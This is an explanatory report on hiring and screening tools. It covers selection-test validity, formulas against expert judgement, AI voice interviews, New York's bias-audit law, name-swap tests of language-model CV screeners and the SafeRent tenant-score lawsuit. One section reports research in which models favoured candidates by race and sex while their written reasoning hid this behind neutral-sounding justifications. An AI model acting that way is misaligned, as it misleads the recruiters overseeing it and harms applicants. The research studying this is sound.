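They also argue that for decades psychologists, themselves included, corrected too much for missing applicants. Earlier reviews took the size of the correction from studies where employers had hired by the test, then applied it to studies of current staff hired in some other way. Hiring the top half by test score cuts the spread of scores to 60% of the applicants' spread, so the correction multiplies r by about 1.67. If the employer instead hired by interview, and interview and test scores correlate at 0.5 or less, staff keep at least 90% of the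 applicants' spread in test scores, so r needs little correction. The exception is when the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten.

With smaller corrections, or none, the validity estimates for many methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale, now rank first. The estimate is 0.40 for job-knowledge tests (a P of 63%), 0.29 for assessment centres, which put candidates through simulated work exercises, and 0.19 for conscientiousness questionnaires (56%). The estimate for integrity tests, 0.31, is the average of estimates from two large reviews, 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has explained the difference between them.

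The new estimates most hurt the standing of the general cognitive ability test, which psychologists had long considered the best single predictor, as *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, explains. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and his co-authors then discussed how employers should redesign their hiring. Critics replied that this was premature because the new estimates rest on too many subjective decisions. They also argue that ability tests look weaker than they are when reviewers skip the correction and ignore how complex the jobs were. The dispute is hard to settle because many of the original studies didn't record how widely applicants' scores varied.

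### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions from the same information. In a 1996 tally quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found that no more than 5% of 136 studies in many fields favoured the experts.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 17 studies, with 25 samples, in which experts and a formula both predicted how people would do in jobs or at university, using material such as test scores, interview ratings and personality questionnaires. The experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and often more. For job performance, the formulas' predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.44 on average and the experts' at 0.28. The gap was similar for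 performance in training (0.31 against 0.16) and smaller for promotion (0.42 against 0.36).

In terms of P, 64.5% of the people whom the formula puts in the top half belong there, against 59% for the experts. Both are wrong more than a third of the time, but the formula improves on a coin toss by 14.5 percentage points and the experts by 9. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if experts combine the data instead of a formula.

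The experts do worse mainly because they are inconsistent. An assessor might give most weight to the test for one candidate and to the interview for the next. Research on such judgements finds that these changes in weighting add little or nothing to accuracy. If researchers work out the average weights an expert has used in the past and apply them to every candidate, the resulting formula usually predicts better than the expert.

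The gap of 0.16 may somewhat overstate the formulas' advantage, because an equation fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Kuncel and colleagues adjusted for this, and under their strictest adjustment the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes they studied. But in five of the nine job-performance samples, the formula wasn't fitted to any data. It added or averaged the scores with equal weights, and it still predicted better than the experts each time, by between 0.07 and 0.12. An employer could do the same in a spreadsheet and show a rejected applicant exactly how it reached the total.

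### A job test that managers could overrule

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied how managers use applicants' test scores. They had records from 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service work. The data supplier did not let them name the job, but it resembles data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire on their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and a proprietary algorithm rated 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour and could ignore it.

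The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that did not yet. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, and the share who lasted at least six months rose by 6 percentage points. Longer stays are valuable to these firms because half of their workers leave within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

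The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. Each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant, they counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant left without a job. They then divided the total by the largest number possible with those applicants. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. That counts as eight exceptions, because eight greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring three yellows ahead of all ten greens would have made 30, so the exception rate is 27%. The average rate across the data was 22%.

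Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less at locations that made many exceptions. It raised tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but the researchers' estimates imply a gain of about 9% at a location one standard deviation above the average.

 

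This pattern could arise without any bad judgement. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned the job down would look as though she had overruled the test. But the result held when they kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green had turned the job down. They also looked at applicants who were passed over at first but hired later. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

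### Whether managers should stop overruling the test

In the real data, managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations did worse, but this doesn't show that managers should never override a good test. Suppose two managers each hire 100 people. Anna makes ten exceptions, all for good reasons, and each of those workers stays 20 days longer than the person the test preferred. Ben makes the same ten exceptions and another 30 on a hunch, and each of those 30 workers stays 20 days less. Compared with following the test strictly, Anna's hires stay two days longer on average and Ben's stay four days less. Ben makes more exceptions and does worse, but banning exceptions would make Anna's results worse.

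A firm would have to randomly assign some managers to follow the test, and let the others choose freely, to find out whether banning exceptions would help overall. Hoffman and colleagues say they did not run this experiment. Their evidence gives firms good reason to question managers who hire reds over better-rated applicants, but much less reason to stop them from choosing a yellow over a green. They also mention theoretical work by Alexander Frankel in which the best policy can be to cap the number of exceptions.

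Managers sometimes know things that a test does not, such as when an applicant explains that she misread half the questionnaire, and this is the usual defence of letting them override it. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, the experts in the studies that Kuncel and colleagues collected often had extra information too, and their predictions were still worse on average than the formulas'. Managers probably believe they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have.

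A stronger objection is that the test predicts how long people stay, which is only part of doing a job well, since a capable worker may leave quickly for something better. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. Those who stayed longer tended to produce more, so tenure is a reasonable stand-in for performance in these jobs. But workers rated green produced no more per hour than those rated red. That may be because managers hired only the most promising reds, or because the test does not measure productivity. Output did not rise when managers made exceptions either, so there is no sign that they were accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers.

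The type of job studied also limits the conclusion. These employees do one task, alone, and the managers who hire them generally do not supervise them afterwards, so the managers have little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think private judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, and cite a study in which expert reviewers spotted good scientific proposals that CVs and other metrics did not reveal. But many of the samples in the 2013 review came from assessment centres, which employers mostly use for managers and professionals, and formulas outperformed human judgement there too.

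Discretion can also protect applicants from arbitrary differences between models. Two equally accurate models may score the same person differently because of minor choices their developers made. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested the effect of such differences in a randomised experiment with 19,545 cases at a selective American university. Admissions staff made much the same decisions whether they saw a more or a less favourable prediction for an applicant. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences in scores, but staff who barely respond to predictions will also gain little from accurate ones.

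### AI interviewers in the Philippines

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it. The largest trial of AI interviewing reversed the roles this suggests, with software asking the questions and people making the decisions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the trial, conducted with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for these entry-level jobs, which pay roughly $280 to $435 a month.

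The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. About 60% went to an AI voice agent, 20% to a human recruiter, and 20% to a group that could choose between the two. The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Everyone who finished the interview then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test before deciding whether to make an offer. The firm's recruiters mostly expected the AI interviews to be worse.

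| Per 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |

AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Because the assignment was random, differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain these results. In both groups, 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later, so the 17% increase came from more people starting rather than from new hires staying longer.

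That is still a good result for the firm. Recruiters who lowered their standards would normally make more offers and get worse hires, but the additional hires here seem to have been no worse. The transcripts suggest this is because the software followed the interview guide more closely than the recruiters did, and structured interviews work by asking everyone the same things. The typical AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five in the typical human interview, partly because recruiters ended more interviews early.

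However, using AI interviewers also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, but they had never spoken to the applicants whose AI interviews they judged. Recruiters gave fewer low ratings after AI interviews and relied more on the language test when deciding. Some of the effect might therefore come from this separation, which a firm could introduce without AI. A further group, in which recruiters judged their colleagues' interviews, would have shown how much of the effect it explained.

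A month is also a short time, even in call centres. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and the three measures of productivity covered different sets of workers and months. The productivity finding makes a large drop in quality less likely, but it comes from one recruitment company and mostly one type of job.

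The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants refused to keep talking to the agent, and 7% of the interviews had technical failures. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid post as the recruitment company's chief AI economist after the study ended. That connection had limited room to affect the main results, because they are simple counts and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

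When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a later study that used these data to model what happens if employers treat the choice as a sign of ability. In the model, employers and strong applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment. Combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results in the simulations, but no trial has yet tested that prediction on these applicants.

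## Testing software that scores CVs: New York's audits and controlled experiments

The recruitment company in the Philippine trial let researchers assign its applicants at random and see who kept the job. Employers rarely give outsiders that much access, so regulators and researchers usually test hiring software in other ways, such as comparing how often it selects people from different groups or feeding it altered CVs to see what changes. New York City requires the first of these. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) says the city's law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

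### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must have published a summary of the results on its website. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

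The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly in its 2023 rules. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The rules also require that a computer helped to choose the inputs and their weights, which would have excluded the age cut-off that iTutorGroup allegedly used.

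Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they weight its score, which nobody outside either company can see. If one company gives a CV score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law applies because the score counts for more than either of the others. If the other company weights all three equally, it needs no audit.

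The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific position. DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of old CVs or picks people to invite to apply. Workday's Fetch feature seems to fall outside the law when it suggests earlier applicants for new openings.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A standing notice on the careers page is enough, even if it mentions no particular job. Candidates may request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this by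 describing a right to "opt out" of the tool.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. The employer is liable even if it bought the software, because the vendor has no duty to get an audit. In the Workday case, by contrast, the applicants sued the vendor, not the employers.

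### What the audit measures

The auditor has to calculate the selection-rate ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio, for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The rules of the City of New York include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
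| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Only the last group falls below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but selecting one more of those 17 women would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may also leave the group out, because it makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio for Black men is above the threshold at 0.81, but the difference between their selection rate and that of white men is about 2.5 standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce. The required calculations do not include a test of statistical significance, so readers of the published summary would have to do one themselves.

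The method has a bigger weakness for tools that give scores. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview only the people at the very top. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and 260 from A and 240 from B score above the median. B's share divided by A's is 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 100, and 70 of them are from A and 30 from B, the same ratio for interview rates is 0.43, but the required figure is still 0.92.

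Pooling can hide a disparity too. Several employers may share one audit if each has given the auditor its own data, and a first-time user of the tool can rely on other companies' data alone. DCWP does not require these companies to hire for similar jobs. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a bank, where the tool selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Another 500 men and 500 women apply to a hospital, where it selects 20% of the men and 40% of the women. The pooled selection rate is 30% for both sexes, so the ratio is 1.00 and shows no disparity, even though the tool selects one sex at half the rate of the other at each employer.

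The required calculations use no data on job performance, so even a perfect ratio would not show whether the tool picks good workers. A lottery would get a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group without predicting performance at all, while a test that predicts performance well might fall below 0.8. The audit therefore addresses the first step of a disparate-impact case, whether there is a disparity, but not the second, whether the practice is job-related. It also leaves out age and disability, so it could not have helped the applicants aged 40 and over who are suing Workday.

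*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also limit the data to certain periods or regions, provided the summary gives the source of the data and an explanation. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model or training data.

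Local Law 144 lets an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and in December 2025 New York State expressly added disparate-impact claims to its human rights law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes the risk for employers that keep using a tool when their data show a disparity. An audit that finds a disparity gives rejected applicants part of the evidence they need to sue, so an employer that expects such a result has a good reason not to publish it.

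### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures suggest mass disobedience but cannot establish it. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law does not cover the software it uses. It might still be looking for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, or have had an audit done and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The city keeps no central register of audits, so researchers cannot be sure they have found all the published ones.

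Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York treat groups similarly, because employers with low ratios had the most reason not to publish.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, judged the city's enforcement ineffective. DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). DCWP had acknowledged in testimony to the City Council that complaints were few, and had described its approach as "education-first".

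The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because violations were hard to recognise and report. Applicants normally learn about the software from the notice, so they are unlikely to complain when an employer illegally gives none. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

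DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how the companies posted the results. Neither review could identify employers that had published no audit, because both covered only companies that had published one.

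DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the agency relied on complaints and rarely received them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use the city's technical experts and examine the tools themselves more often. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

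The city has since gained more capacity to enforce Local Law 144 but has not amended it. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill sent to committee in May, would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI. In September DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. On 1 October DCWP and two other agencies declared that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a violation, as Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports. In late November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) still described the law as requiring an audit, publication and notice, as it did originally. The new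 division could easily recalculate selection rates if DCWP demanded the records behind them.

### Changing only the name

Even a correct selection-rate ratio does not show why two groups are selected at different rates. If women applying for a job have fewer years of experience on average, a tool that rewards experience will select a smaller share of them, whether or not it also reacts to their sex. Researchers can test whether it does by giving the software two copies of the same CV with different names. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this design famous in 2003, when they used it on human employers.

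The two methods catch different problems. If a tool marks down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, it may reject far more mothers than fathers. A selection-rate audit could detect this, but a name-swap experiment would miss it because both copies of the CV contain the gap.

Early name-swap studies of language models found that a short instruction to ignore race and sex removed most or all of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write. They used real CVs from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They told each model to act as a screening agent and say whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against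 bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

The warnings worked with a bare prompt, and the four open models, whose weights anyone can download, showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three leading American developers, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta and the models had to answer with only yes or no.

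Asking those three developers' models to reason in writing before answering removed the measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the largest average gap was about 12 points, and with particular warnings it reached 15. The results followed no pattern that would let an employer predict which prompt was safe.

Every time, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap stayed about as large when they deleted those phrases, and they did not find the cause. The plaintiffs in the Workday case allege bias in the opposite direction, but in different software. A gap in the direction found here can still be unlawful, because US employment law protects white and male applicants too.

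A 12-point gap is more serious when fewer people get interviews. If a model recommends 92% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. At 22% and 10%, the ratio is 0.45, so the disfavoured group has less than half the other's chance.

Deleting names from CVs does not make them anonymous, because other details can also signal race. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the identifying details and added membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white institutions of roughly similar standing in the same cities. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. This supports the argument of Derek Mobley's lawyers that software can react to a college's name, though here the name helped the candidate.

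These results do not measure bias in hiring today. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones. The prompts generally lacked the detailed job description a real employer would supply, and the CVs came from one field. A larger study by An and colleagues, which Karvonen and Marks cite, included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points. The more lasting result is that a model can pass a simple test and then fail when the prompt changes in a way unrelated to race or sex. This is a serious problem for shared audits, because a vendor's audit based on other companies' data may not apply to an employer that puts its own culture statement into the prompt.

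### Written reasons that leave out the cause

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but a recruiter who reads it may not catch bias. Karvonen and Marks examined this reasoning in cases where the models' decisions showed a clear gap by race or sex. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found race or sex mentioned as a reason.

Karvonen and Marks then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They picked out the 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the name, and again found no acknowledgement of race or sex in the reasoning. The model justified its decisions with neutral-sounding comments about the candidate.

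Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it omits something that affected the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the problem depends on the task. A model solving a hard mathematics problem has to write out some of the steps it needs, so its reasoning is more likely to show how it reached the answer. Almost any CV, however, contains reasons both to accept and to reject the candidate, so a model can reach a decision first and find an acceptable justification afterwards. Human recruiters can do the same, but they are harder to test this way because they would notice if they were shown the same CV under another name.

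A recruiter who approves the software's recommendations one at a time therefore has little chance of spotting the bias, since each explanation looks reasonable by itself. Reversing some recommendations doesn't help much, unless she happens to choose the biased ones. Suppose the software recommends 52% of one group and 40% of an equally qualified one, and she reverses one recommendation in ten, regardless of group. The rates become 51.6% and 42%, which narrows the gap only from 12 percentage points to 9.6. To remove the gap this way, she would have to reverse half of all the recommendations, which would make her decisions random.

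Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on texts about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u, of length 1, along which the activations differ by race. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model later read a CV, they replaced each activation v with

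v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of the activation along the race direction. The formula moves every activation to the same position, b, and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. If the averages for the two groups were at 4 and −2, for example, every activation would move to 1. The researchers did the same for sex.

This reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college test, although the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios that signalled race in other ways. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model from a vendor cannot use it, though the developer could. It also covers only traits that somebody has thought to look for.

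### Scoring the same CV twice

A name-swap experiment also has to allow for chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can get a different verdict on a second run. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 CVs under two names each, and the verdict changes with the name for 100 of them. If 50 of the changes favour each name, the interview rates are equal and the tool is merely inconsistent. If 80 favour one name and 20 the other, the interview rates differ by 6 percentage points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

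Inconsistency is a problem even when it favours nobody. Suppose a tool scores CVs out of 100 with a pass mark of 70, and repeated scores for one CV follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A candidate who averages 85 will fail about once in 740 attempts. One who averages 72 will pass 66% of the time, and two runs will produce opposite results 45% of the time. A vendor that tests repeatability only on obviously strong and weak CVs will therefore report excellent results, even though chance largely determines whether borderline candidates pass.

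The employer can reduce this by scoring each CV several times and taking the average. With nine runs, the standard deviation of the average falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the candidate who averages 72 passes 88% of the time. Averaging does not reduce a preference for certain names, because that preference shifts the score in the same direction on every run.

Running an identical file again is also the easiest test of repeatability. A tool could pass it and still give a different result when an applicant moves her education above her work history or rewrites a sentence. A tester can check for this by making several versions of each CV, with the same facts in a different order or wording, and counting how often the result changes. Language models should write some of the versions, since many applicants use them to polish their CVs. If each model also scores every version, the tester can see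 whether it scores its own writing higher, which would favor applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer.

Switching models can affect a candidate's result more than changing the CV. When Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so they had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. A model that judges one CV at a time cannot compare it with the others, so it has to set its own threshold for the top 10%, and these two versions from the same developer set very different ones. An employer whose vendor switched from one to the other could lose almost its whole shortlist without changing its criteria, and Local Law 144 requires a new audit only once a year.

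### When many employers share one tool

Employers that share a tool also share its errors, so they all reject the same good applicants. Suppose a suitable person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. The chance that all ten reject this person is about 6 in a million if their errors are independent, and 30% if they all use the same tool in the same way.

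Both cases involve 3,000 wrongful rejections, but with a shared tool the same 300 people receive all of them. An employer could not tell the two cases apart from its own records, because it rejects 300 good applicants in both. With a shared tool, applying more widely does not help these applicants unless they find an employer that does not use it.

If five of the ten employers use one tool and five use another, and the two tools make independent errors, the chance of being rejected everywhere falls from 30% to 9%. With five independent tools, it falls to about 0.24%. But tools from different vendors may not be independent, since they may use the same language model or different models with similar training. Karvonen and Marks tested models from several competing companies, and whenever a race or sex gap appeared, it favoured the same group. This is evidence that some of the models' errors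 have a common source, but it does not show how often two models reject the same suitable person.

These results also give some reason for optimism. The size of the gap changed with the company description, the form of the answer and the wording of the warning, so two employers that use the same model with different prompts may well reject different people. This sensitivity makes a tool harder to audit, but it can also keep the tool from making the same mistakes at every employer.

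Researchers can measure how far two tools share their errors. If each wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants and the errors are independent, both will reject 9% of them. Suppose they actually both reject 21%. The correlation between their errors is then

(0.21 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.57

where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The difficulty is that nobody knows which of the rejected applicants were suitable.

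Comparing the tools' verdicts gives part of the answer without that knowledge. If two tools give opposite verdicts on an applicant, exactly one is wrong, and if they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. So if they disagree on 50 of 1,000 applicants, exactly 50 errors were made by only one tool, and the tools share all their other errors. A regulator could make this comparison by sending the same CVs through several vendors' products. New York's audits cannot show whether every tool rejects the same people, because they report selection rates by group, and those people may be spread evenly across the groups.

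## Tenant screening scores: the SafeRent case

Landlords, like employers, share screening software, so a renter with a bad score can be refused by one building after another. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, which helps low-income people near Boston find homes, reported that the largest property managers were the most likely to use SafeRent or a similar company, so it could no longer regularly encourage its clients to apply to them. In May 2022 the agency and two renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent Solutions over the score it sells to landlords.

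### What landlords and applicants see

In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the judge in the case, Kelley (2023), summarized the complaint's allegations about the SafeRent Score. The score runs from 200 to 800 and combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and past evictions, each weighted by how well it predicts "lease performance". Each landlord chooses a minimum score in advance and can also set a range in which it will accept an applicant with conditions. SafeRent then returns a verdict of accept, decline or conditional. Landlords cannot change the formula, and they choose a minimum without SafeRent telling them how it weights the factors or exactly where its data come from.

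Louis and Douglas are Black women who pay part of their rent with federal housing vouchers. A local housing agency uses these vouchers to pay some or all of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The voucher covered about 69% of Louis's rent and 57% of Douglas's. Vouchers cover over 73% of rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented them.

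When Louis applied for a flat managed by Metropolitan Management Group, the company wrote that the screening service had "denied" her tenancy because her score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it accepted no appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime. Douglas's prospective landlord told her that the screening had found unsatisfactory credit and a housing court record. She appealed with help from a local housing group, and the landlord accepted her as a tenant.

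### Does bad credit predict a loss when a voucher pays the rent?

The plaintiffs mainly challenged the score's validity. The score is supposed to predict how a tenant will perform on a lease, but much of it comes from credit history, which includes debts unrelated to renting and leaves out income and savings. People who qualify for vouchers have low incomes and therefore often have low credit scores. But a public agency pays most of their rent because their incomes are low, and they can ask for relief from the minimum payment if they lose a job. The formula counted the effects of poverty against these applicants but ignored the voucher subsidy that protects the landlord.

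Suppose the rent is $1,500 a month and a certain score means a 20% chance that the tenant will miss three months' rent. Without a voucher, three missed months cost the landlord $4,500, so the expected loss is $900. If a voucher pays 69% of the rent, the tenant's share is $465 a month, three missed months cost $1,395, and the expected loss is $279. An applicant without a voucher would pose the same expected loss only if her chance of missing three months' rent were about 6%. In general, a voucher that pays a share *v* of the rent multiplies the expected loss from missed rent by (1 − *v*), even if the tenant is no more likely to pay her own part.

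A landlord could object that a default also brings legal fees, repairs and weeks with the flat empty. If these add $3,000 per default, the expected loss becomes $1,500 without a voucher and $879 with one, so the voucher reduces it by about 41% instead of 69%. How inaccurate the score is for voucher holders therefore depends on what "lease performance" includes.

The score may still have had some predictive value. Even the complaint repeated that applicants with higher scores generally do better than those with lower ones. But that describes applicants as a whole, and a score can rank people correctly while overstating the risk for an entire group, as EuroSCORE did with heart patients. If SafeRent's score overstated the risk for voucher holders, a landlord with a fixed minimum score would turn away too many of them.

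To find out, SafeRent would have had to compare scores with actual losses among tenants who use vouchers. Kelley mentions no such comparison in the ruling, and the case settled before any evidence SafeRent had could come out at trial. The selective labels problem would also complicate the comparison, because a landlord who enforces a minimum score never learns how the people below it would have behaved. But some of the missing records exist in this case. Douglas got her flat on appeal and Louis rented from another landlord, so a researcher could collect payment records for low-scoring voucher holders like them from the landlords who accepted them.

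### Who refused Mary Louis?

SafeRent asked Kelley to dismiss the case, arguing that it is not a landlord and makes no housing decisions. Metropolitan had told Louis that it did not control the decision, so both companies denied responsibility for refusing her.

Kelley let the claims under the Fair Housing Act proceed on 26 July 2023. One provision of the Act covers anyone who refuses to rent or "otherwise make[s] unavailable" a home because of race or national origin. She read those words as referring to the results of an action, whoever takes it. In January 2023 the federal government had also argued that the Act covers screening companies, according to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023). On the facts alleged, SafeRent did have authority over the decision, since it alone controlled the formula, it advertised the score as a way to "automate human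 judgment", and Metropolitan treated the result as final. But Douglas's successful appeal shows that at least one landlord could overrule the screening.

SafeRent also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on who got housing. The plaintiffs had national credit statistics, which showed that 45.1% of Black consumers, 31.5% of Hispanic consumers and 18.3% of white consumers had subprime scores in October 2021. A landlord who refused everyone with subprime credit would accept 54.9%, 68.5% and 81.7% of these groups, respectively. The acceptance rate for Black applicants would be 0.67 times the white rate, which fails the four-fifths rule of thumb used in employment cases. The rate for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 times the white rate, which passes.

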